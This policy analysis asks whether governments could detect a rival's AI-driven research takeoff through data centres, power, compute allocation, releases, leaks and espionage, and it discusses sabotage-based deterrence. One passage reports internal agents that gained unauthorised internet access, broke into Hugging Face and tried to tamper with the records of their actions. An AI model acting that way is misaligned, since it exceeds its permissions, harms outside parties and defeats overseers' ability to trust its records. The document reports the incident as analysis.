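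| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 (42 MW) | 20 months | 170 MW, 34 months after land clearing |

Colossus 2 gave so little notice partly because the company started with an existing building and cleared the land next to it. A state that watches only for new buildings could have even less notice. At Horinger, Epoch AI allows just three months for installing servers in an otherwise complete building. If a rival had such buildings ready for ordinary commercial use, the observer would have seen them go up long before anyone decided what to put in them.

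These intervals are useful warning time only if the takeoff can't begin until the site opens. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, research reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months. If the rival cleared land when this acceleration began, a site built as fast as Colossus 2 would open before research reached twice its starting pace, while one built as slowly as Horinger would open after the tenfold speed-up. In both cases, an observer would see the cleared land only once the acceleration had begun.

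### Cooling equipment and power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a site's cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing it can support. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most of this equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate the site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity available for computing hardware.

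Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Most results are less precise. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site it estimates at 500 megawatts could easily have 360 or 700.

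Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outdoor fans.

Satellites can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, moving fan blades left coloured streaks in the images, and water vapour rose from some of the towers. Infrared images could help too, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. These signs show that a new site has opened, but they appear too late to give advance notice of it.

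A site in operation may use less than its full capacity. Measuring its electricity use requires meter readings or grid data, which a foreign government may not have, and grid data might not include a site with its own turbines. Visible equipment is therefore a better guide to a rival's computing capacity than to how much of it the rival is using.

### From chip count to power demand

Colossus 2 is a good test of these methods because the SpaceX filing gives figures to check them against. The filing lists three batches of Nvidia processors:

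- about 110,000, using approximately 210 megawatts
- another 110,000, using 220 megawatts
- at least 220,000 more, using over 400 megawatts.

Together these come to about 440,000 chips and 830 megawatts, or roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip. That is the power of whole servers, including their ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building:

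830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW of IT power

Cooling and other losses come on top. For companies outside the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI usually assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.4 times its IT power:

946 MW × 1.4 = about 1,320 MW in total

For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, which analysts would write as 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

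Overhead images give similar results. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, 10% less than the estimate based on chips. Cleanview estimated the turbines' capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, close to the estimated total demand. The agreement is impressive, but Epoch AI had adjusted its cooling model to fit earlier reference data, and its analysts knew what the filing said when they interpreted the images.

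Without the filing, the number of chips would have been much less certain. Cleanview's own figure is roughly 550,000, which at the same power per chip would need nearly 1,200 megawatts of IT power. That is well above the estimate from cooling but just inside its usual margin of error. A reader who misunderstood the unit could also be wrong by a factor of two, since Nvidia's GB200 contains two of the processors that companies often count separately.

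An observer also needs to know the chip type to convert power into computing speed. Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt because Nvidia's chips are more efficient than Huawei's. If a Chinese company secretly obtained Nvidia's latest chips and put them in a building like Horinger, an outsider who assumed they were Huawei's could underestimate its compute by that factor.

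### Finding sites that nobody has declared

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten examine whether states could find a data centre they had not heard of, and conclude that states could detect most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Sites that use less power have cooling equipment similar to that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

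The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, because they have other sources and perhaps better images. There are also few enough large sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, although it probably leaves out many Chinese and privately run ones.

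Finding a data centre doesn't show that it is for AI. Scher and Thiergart consider satellites unlikely to tell AI data centres from others, but Epoch AI has had some success. At Horinger, it concluded that two of the three building zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. Electricity records have a similar problem, because other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, also draw steady power day and night. The United States had at least 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts.

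A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% as many as Colossus 2. A rival could run many of the small experiments in Barnett's catalogue there, but the site would be far too small to train a leading model quickly. So if a takeoff depends on huge new clusters, another state is most likely to miss the sites that matter least. Many small sites could still add up to a lot of compute.

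Developers can also make all of these signs harder to read. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that an observer can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, though it would be only about a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give satellite images and public information only a supporting role in the search for hidden sites. They looked for methods that would work against a state determined to cheat, and judged these two too limited or too easy to evade. They are more hopeful about national intelligence agencies, which can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, and may succeed without the other state's cooperation. But they say it is unclear how effective intelligence work would be, and warn that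 counterintelligence could hinder methods that rely on people.

Hundreds of people usually work on a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this number could fall as AI systems take over the research, leaving fewer people who might reveal it. But they expect data centres to still need people to build and maintain them. In a takeoff, spies might therefore find it easier to learn about a new data centre than about the research inside it.

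Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and intelligence can reveal the "broad shape" of a rival's investment in compute and power. Even rough data on electricity use can help expose an undisclosed data centre, though it reveals very little about the calculations inside. They doubt that hacking and espionage could give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes.

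Both groups were studying how to check an agreement under which states would declare their data centres, so an inspector who found an undeclared one would have evidence of a violation. Without an agreement, a state has no declarations to compare with what it finds, and a data centre it didn't know about may just be one that nobody had reported. Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and has covered the United States most thoroughly.

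### Who uses the machines, and for what

Even a complete map of the world's data centres would not show what their owners were doing with them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that one site can run many workloads at once and that several companies can share it. Financial filings rarely help, because a company that expects to serve customers and run automated research on the same chips can truthfully say that the site serves its AI business.

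The company using a data centre may not own it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes an older SpaceX site in Memphis with about 276,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity. Anthropic gained the use of one of the world's larger AI data centres without building anything, so an observer watching for construction would have seen no sign of it. Outsiders know about this deal, but Epoch AI says such arrangements are often secret.

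When companies can rent chips abroad, it is hard to tell which country has the compute. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia can't show whether the main customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Counting only the data centres in China would therefore have underestimated what Chinese companies could train.

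The United States had trouble following even the chips that Chinese companies bought abroad. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued guidance explaining that companies with headquarters or a parent company in China need a licence for chips wherever they take delivery (BIS, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The question was still open a year after the possible loophole appeared, even though the American government had legal authority over these sales and a close relationship with Nvidia.

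A further rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers the use of chips as well as their ownership. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). To apply the rule, officials need to know who the customers are and how much computing they buy. Images and power readings don't show this, so officials have to get it from the companies that run the data centres.

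If companies comply, the rule could make Chinese AI development easier to observe, since more of it would have to run on chips inside China. If they don't, American estimates of Chinese compute could become less accurate, because companies would have a new reason to conceal their customers. China has no similar way to learn about American developers. It doesn't control the supply of the chips they use, so it can't require data centres to disclose their customers in return for chips.

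### One project among many

A rival's new data centre would also be one of many. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

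If Colossus 2 ran at full power all year, it would use

1.32 GW × 8,760 hours = about 11.6 terawatt-hours

That is 2.4% of what all data centres used in 2025. The projected increase averages 103 terawatt-hours a year, so the world would add the equivalent of about nine such sites every year even without a takeoff. An observer could easily see a tenth site but would find it hard to tell that it was the one being used for a takeoff.

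Unusual size would not be much of a clue either, because record-breaking sites are now normal. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. At that rate, an observer whose power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 could easily mistake a site that is on trend for one about five months ahead of it, or the reverse.

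Companies have already announced much larger sites. Microsoft's Fairwater project in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the present capacity of any site Epoch AI tracks. A government that planned a takeoff for 2028 could use a data centre that other states had expected for years.

A surge would be easier to recognise in a country that is building less. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Horinger is typical of large Chinese sites, a Chinese project on the scale of Colossus 2 would be far larger than earlier ones, and American analysts would have good reason to ask what it was for. Chinese analysts would see several projects of that size under construction in the United States, most of them with a plausible commercial purpose.

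## What would show if the takeoff ran on existing data centres?

Suppose the rival already owns or rents enough chips for a takeoff, and other states know where they are. Only the use of the chips would change, so an observer would have to look for signs of what the developer is doing with them or of what the work produces.

Training, experiments and serving customers all run on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Satellite images and power records can show that a site is busy, but not what its chips are calculating. Serving customers and automated research are especially hard to tell apart, because a model fixing a bug for a paying customer and a model fixing a bug in the developer's own training code are both doing inference. A developer could switch chips from one job to the other remotely.

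Steady power use day and night would not be a sign of a takeoff. A takeoff might flatten a data centre's daily pattern of power use, since customers are busiest during the working day and automated research can run all night. But a developer that is short of compute has good reason to run research when customers are less busy, even without a takeoff.

### Moving compute from customers to research

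Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives a rare view of how a developer divides its compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated one-third or less went to serving customers.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that inference took about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending. If both figures are right, the share spent on serving customers fell while AI was taking over more of the company's research. That would be consistent with an early takeoff, but also with a company training larger models for ordinary commercial reasons. The two figures also may not measure quite the same thing.

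Shifting compute from customers to research can also add only so much. If customers use a third of the compute and research uses the rest, a company that abandoned its customers altogether would increase its research compute by only half. The bigger change would happen within the research budget, as AI systems took over choosing and running experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, suggests comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. An outsider can't work out that ratio from the R&D total alone.

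Without a filing, an outsider could estimate a developer's total compute, subtract what its customers seem to use and attribute the rest to research. But that requires knowing how many requests the customers make and how much compute each one takes. Suppose customers appear to use 30% of the total, but the true figure could be anywhere from half to twice that. Research then takes between 40% and 85%, so research's share could double without contradicting the estimate.

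A takeoff would make this method less reliable, because automated researchers would probably find ways to run models with less compute. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosures, serving customers takes 51% of a company's compute and research on capabilities takes 20%. If a new method halved the compute needed for each answer, the company could move about 25 percentage points to research, more than doubling its research compute, without customers noticing. A company could get a similar result by training a small model to imitate its best one and selling access to the small one.

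Without such savings, a developer that took compute from customers would have to raise prices, tighten usage limits or let the service slow down. Any customer can see these changes, but a surge in demand would cause them too.

### Delayed and withheld products

Developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues expect that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive advantage. The gap between its internal and public models would then be informative, but outsiders can test only the public ones.

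Even if a developer released its best model every six months, rivals would see the takeoff late. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles about 1.4 times in the six months before the first release, compared with 1.3 times at today's pace, so that release would look normal. The second release would follow another 2.3 doublings and look impressive. The third would follow more than five further doublings, and by then research would be running at more than ten times its original speed.

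A missing release is also hard to interpret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and its reasons for keeping this quiet aren't entirely clear. A foreign analyst who noticed a delay couldn't tell whether the cause was a government veto, a failed training run, or a decision to keep a very good model for research.

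Released models offer some evidence about what comes next. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then having ideas, and finally setting a research strategy. How fast models climb the lower rungs may suggest when they will reach the top. But good tests of the upper rungs are scarce, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress on them may be limited until shortly before full automation.

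### Papers, security and staff

Outsiders would learn something from a halt in a laboratory's publications only if it had published regularly before. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found five openly available papers from DeepSeek since its founding in 2023. At that rate, half a year without a paper would mean little. The leading American companies already keep much of their work private.

The DeepSeek papers were more useful as a record of who did the research. The Hoover researchers traced the authors' careers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Tracing careers this way gives good evidence of a country's supply of researchers, but it would become less useful in a takeoff because an author list can't show how much of the work AI systems did.

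A developer would have good reason to tighten security during a takeoff, since a stolen model could let a rival catch up quickly. But developers also have ordinary reasons to do so, including cyberattacks and attempts to distil their models. A foreign intelligence service might notice the change only by losing a source, which would leave it knowing less about the developer at a time when it had more reason to worry.

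Outsiders can follow hiring more easily, through job advertisements and public profiles. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon. But they note that this sign could come late in a fast takeoff, because a company could sideline people before it changed whom it hired or fired. Layoffs also have many possible explanations, and the company would choose which one to give.

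A developer's intentions are much easier to learn than its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails. But OpenAI and Xiaomi have declared similar aims, so outsiders can't tell from such declarations which developer is close to succeeding.

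### Results and accidents

A sudden run of results in mathematics, software or cyber operations would be harder to explain away. It would show what a developer's systems can do, including those that no outsider has tested. But the developer usually decides whether to publish a proof or sell a program, and a state that used AI to break into foreign networks would try to hide it.

A result also depends on how much compute the developer used. A company might solve a famous problem because its models had improved greatly, or because it ran many copies of an existing model for weeks. Outsiders can't infer how fast the models are improving unless they know how much compute the result took and have an earlier result to compare it with.

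Accidents can reveal capabilities that a developer did not intend to show. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

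The victim of a break-in may discover it even if the developer says nothing, so incidents are one of the few signs that a developer can't simply withhold. In this case, though, the details came largely from OpenAI and from investigators who studied the agents' behaviour. A foreign government could learn from the incident that OpenAI was running large numbers of internal agents and that they could attack real systems, but not whether such agents were also speeding up AI research. A developer with better containment might never have such an accident.

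### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders can know a lot about a company and still misjudge what it is about to produce. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. FDD's think-tank brief *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) reports DeepSeek's claim that R1 compared well with leading Western models on important tests, and adds that the company had allegedly used a fraction of the money and computing power. The venture capitalist and White House adviser Marc Andreessen compared the release to the launch of the first satellite. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

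Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, although the company had operated openly. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists the evidence that was available beforehand. Chinese media had published admiring profiles since 2023, with details of the company's ambitions and the size of its new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and its V3 model had come out that December.

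The column suggests that intelligence agencies did some initial research but didn't warn policymakers about what DeepSeek had achieved. That is plausible, but most of the agencies' work is classified, and officials can overlook a warning. The column acknowledges that it benefits from hindsight. Many start-ups get flattering press and move into larger offices, and most don't go on to achieve anything surprising.

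In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek to argue that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. He is criticising a proposal under which states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, which would require each state to know how much progress the others had made. He recommends that states also follow advances in algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. But a company can hide these advances much more easily than it can hide a building.

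The public evidence showed that DeepSeek was a serious developer, but not how good R1 would be. Outsiders learned that because DeepSeek released the model. If the company had kept R1 for its own research, Washington would have had the same press profiles and office measurements to rely on, and would have been surprised later.

### Cryptographic findings that few people knew about

In 2026, American developers kept an important capability to themselves for a time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had found the weaknesses in the preceding months and promptly told the US government. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the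 government's new standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

VandeHei reports that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer and that "the secret held for months". Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

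The news then came out confusingly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the newer, quantum-era encryption standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, but on the same day it joined other government bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging how serious the problem was.

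A foreign government could reasonably conclude that American models had become much better at this kind of mathematics. But it couldn't tell how quickly, because the companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. With those dates, an outsider could compare successive models and estimate the pace at least roughly. Anthropic is also publishing only some of its cryptographic findings. It recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, and says the weaknesses it is withholding are unrelated to those papers.

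The case involved one capability, not a takeoff, and foreign intelligence services may have known about it even though the public didn't. The government also had a strong reason to end the secrecy, since organisations won't hurry to replace their encryption unless somebody warns them. A developer whose research was accelerating might see no similar benefit in going public.

### Could a company keep a takeoff secret?

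Chan and colleagues conclude that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility", because much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they call this reporting incomplete and uneven. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

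A developer might want secrecy to protect its models from theft, to avoid provoking competitors into racing harder, or to keep its government from intervening. A government that saw military value in the work might insist on secrecy. Some people doubt, for several practical reasons, that such a secret could last.

Developers need revenue from customers, whose use of a model may also supply data that helps to train the next one, so a company might have to keep its best models on public sale. But to automate AI research, developers can gather data from their own staff. A company could also sell older or smaller models and reserve the best for research, though customers would then leave for better products unless the company was so far ahead that even its second-best model could compete.

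Investors may also want to see progress before they provide more money, but that matters less to a company that already has plenty. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, the remaining money would pay for more than seven years of compute. Its costs will rise steeply, since it has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but the takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example takes only 17 months to reach a tenfold speed-up.

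Another objection is that staff talk, and hundreds of people would have to keep quiet about something as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion. The cryptography case partly supports this, since VandeHei learned about the government's role while travelling between Washington and San Francisco. But by then, people at several companies and government agencies had kept the secret for months.

Automation could make secrecy easier. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company can monitor every message those workers send and erase their memories. The company could also divide the remaining staff into teams that each know only part of the project. An employee who did speak out might not convince anyone, because people make exaggerated claims about AI all the time. Internal logs or research papers would be much better evidence than a post on social media, but taking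 them would be riskier.

What employees say is often too vague to measure progress. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. His account confirmed that developers relied on AI, but it didn't show how much faster the whole company was moving.

Foreign intelligence services are the most serious obstacle to secrecy. In August 2025, Arnold called security at American laboratories "shockingly lax" and thought that China might find it easier to spy on the United States than the reverse. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, and China's government has fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. Beijing may therefore learn more from spying than Washington does, although Washington learns more from chip sales. Chinese developers partly offset Beijing's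 advantage by releasing open models, which foreign analysts can examine in detail, but analysts can't use these to learn about a better model that the developer has kept back.

Arnold's assessment may be out of date for the most important systems, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. Spies would also have to watch many companies, some with several sites. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote. A state that knew others were spying on it could spread false information to make its progress look slower. Because the same access could let a spy monitor a project or steal from it, a state that discovered a spy would probably assume the purpose was theft.

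These objections make it unlikely that a takeoff could stay secret for years. They are much less convincing against one that stays secret for only a few months, which could be long enough. In Chan and colleagues' example, most of the acceleration takes place in just over three months.

### How often the signs appear, and what they measure

A rival's analysts would have some information every day, but most of the revealing signs appear irregularly or only when the developer allows it.

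| Sign | When outsiders get it | Can the developer withhold it? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, usage limits and speed of service | Continuously | Only by absorbing the cost | How scarce compute for customers is |
| Job advertisements and staff profiles | Continuously | Partly | Earlier staffing decisions |
| Released models | Every few months | Yes | Capability of the models on sale |
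| Financial filings | At fixed intervals, if the company has to file | Partly | Spending, usually in broad categories |
| Papers and announced results | Irregularly | Yes | Selected achievements |
| Accidents that affect outsiders | Irregularly | Not reliably | A capability at one moment |
| Leaks | Irregularly | Not reliably | Whatever the source knows |
| Espionage | For as long as access lasts | Not reliably | Possibly the pace of research itself |

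An observer needs two comparable results and the time between them to measure the pace of progress, and at least three results to see that the pace has changed. Released models come closest to providing such results, because outsiders can give each one the same tests. With a release every six months, three results take a year to collect. By then, research in Chan and colleagues' example would be nearly three times as fast as at the start, and the developer might have better models that it hadn't released.

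Observers could measure the pace more directly only with continuing access to a developer's internal records. Harack and colleagues doubt that espionage can reliably provide that access, and METR's researchers remained uncertain even with Anthropic's data.

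## Can a state conclude from outside signs that no sudden jump is coming?

A government that sees nothing unusual in a rival's AI programme can be reassured only if a takeoff would probably have produced a visible sign. The likelihood of such a sign depends on how much compute the research needs.

### Warning time in three cases

The evidence on bottlenecks leaves three possibilities open. A takeoff might need new hardware to start. It might start on existing hardware but be unable to go past a certain point without more chips. Or software advances alone might keep research accelerating.

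| Case | Signature | Warning time | What silence would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff needs new hardware | Chip purchases, cleared land, new buildings and cooling equipment | About 8 to 20 months from land clearing to first computing, or about three months if the building already exists | A takeoff is unlikely to start soon, unless the rival can rent the chips |
| Existing hardware allows a capped speed-up | At first only weak signs, such as slower service for customers or delayed products; construction later, if the rival tries to raise the ceiling | Possibly none before the first surge, but months before any acceleration that depends on new sites | A long acceleration is unlikely, but a surge could be under way |
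| Software alone keeps accelerating | Released models, announced results, accidents and leaks | About five months in Chan and colleagues' example if the developer keeps releasing its best models, and possibly none if it stops | Very little |

The range of 8 to 20 months comes from the Colossus 2 and Horinger sites, and it counts as warning only if the observer can distinguish the new site from ordinary commercial growth. This is hardest in the United States, so a takeoff there might produce no clear sign even if it needed a lot of new hardware.

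If the speed-up has a ceiling, seeing no construction would reassure a state when the ceiling is low but would be nearly irrelevant when it is high. In the earlier example, a ceiling of four times today's pace left the rival barely ahead of an ordinary developer after a year, while a ceiling of 32 times left it nearly ten times ahead.

The five months for a software takeoff run from the second six-monthly release, the first that would look impressive, to the tenfold speed-up. Nobody knows whether the speed-up is the point at which a response would come too late. If it is, a government that needed three months to agree on a response and carry it out would have only two months to check whether the sign was real.

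A state may correctly conclude that no takeoff is under way, but this may not stay true for long. If a takeoff needs a new data centre and the observer can see that nobody has started building one, the rival probably can't begin for at least eight months. But if software is enough, the rival could begin the next day.

### How much reassurance silence provides

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability in the light of new evidence. For an observer who has looked for signs of a takeoff and found none, it gives

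P = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where:

- P is the chance that a takeoff is under way, given that the observer has seen no sign.
- p is the chance that the observer gave it before looking.
- d is the share of takeoffs that produce a sign the observer notices.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless situations that produce a sign anyway.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a government initially puts the chance that a takeoff is under way at 10%, and the false-alarm rate is also 10%. Out of 1,000 situations that look identical to the government at the start, a takeoff would be under way in 100. Of the other 900, 90 would produce a false alarm and 810 would produce no sign.

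An observer who is sure that a takeoff needs new hardware might expect to see signs in 95% of takeoffs, so five of the 100 takeoffs would go unnoticed. If this observer sees no sign, the chance of a takeoff is 5 ÷ (5 + 810), or 0.6%.

An observer who is sure that software alone is enough for a takeoff might expect signs in only 20% of takeoffs. Of 100 takeoffs, 80 would show no sign, as would 810 cases without a takeoff, so the chance of a takeoff after seeing no sign is 80 ÷ (80 + 810), or 9%. Seeing no sign therefore barely changes this observer's estimate.

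Someone who gives the two views equal weight should expect signs in 57.5% of takeoffs, the average of 95% and 20%. If no sign appears, the chance of a takeoff is 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 810), or 5%. That is half the starting figure, but eight times what the believer in new hardware would conclude from the same lack of signs.

Better satellites would hardly help the undecided observer. Even if they caught every takeoff that needed new hardware, instead of 95% of them, the chance of a takeoff when the observer sees no signs would fall only from 5% to 4.7%. Takeoffs that need no new hardware account for 40 of the 42.5 that go unnoticed.

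To get the figure below 1% with the original detection rates, the observer would have to be about 96% sure that a takeoff needs new hardware. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from their data depending on which kind of compute they assumed research needs. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical forecaster in Patel's debate, still gave a 10–20% chance that a strong feedback loop would run on fixed compute within three years. He must think it at least that likely that such a loop is possible at all, so even he can't be 96% sure that a takeoff needs new hardware.

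The calculation also assumes that a takeoff is equally likely whether or not it needs new hardware. But a takeoff should be easier to start if software alone is enough. Suppose the undecided observer gives it a 15% chance if software is enough and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is still 10%, but seeing no outside signs now lowers it only to 7%.

Watching for longer helps only to a limited extent. If the believer in software looked five times, and each look had an independent 20% chance of catching a takeoff, finding nothing all five times would lower the estimated chance of a takeoff from 10% to 5.8%. The real drop would be smaller because the looks aren't independent, since a developer that can hide its progress in March can probably still hide it in April.

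### What a sign would mean

The same numbers also give the chance of a takeoff if the observers do see a sign. For the believer in new hardware, 95 takeoffs and 90 harmless situations produce a sign, so the chance is 95 ÷ 185, or 51%.

| Observer's view | Takeoffs that produce a sign | Chance of a takeoff after no sign | Chance of a takeoff after a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff needs new hardware | 95% | 0.6% | 51% |
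| Undecided | 57.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Software is enough | 20% | 9% | 18% |

An observer who treated every sign as proof would be wrong about half the time, even with the most informative signs. For the observer who believes in a software-driven takeoff, more than four in five alarms would be false.

A false-alarm rate of 10% may be too low for a country in the middle of a building boom. Suppose half of all harmless situations produced a sign. For an observer who believes a jump would require new hardware, seeing a sign would then mean only a 17% chance that a jump was coming. Seeing no sign would still be reassuring, because the chance would be 1.1%, but a harmless rival would show a sign half the time.

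Arnold gives an example of a false alarm and one of a missed advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese developer had adopted a powerful new model architecture. Hardware is easy to see but also easy to misread, and a better algorithm may leave no visible sign.

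### Deterrence through sabotage

One well-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race requires states to make these judgements. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state seemed close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, its rivals would sabotage the project. Their methods would range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from seeking such control.

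MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the trigger for a response would be a kind of research rather than a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a deterrent threat needs a clearly communicated red line that sets off the response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford lists the clarity of the nuclear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence effective.

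*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) draws the line for deterrence at "intelligence recursion", which it defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research that AI only assists. People inside a company could probably recognise that difference, but a foreign government would find it much harder. Nothing visible at a data centre would show whether AI was completing 26% of R&D work autonomously, as it did at Anthropic in August 2026, or 60% or 100%.

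An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares this problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more intelligence. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and either side's intelligence services are unlikely to be able to judge when a self-improvement loop has begun.

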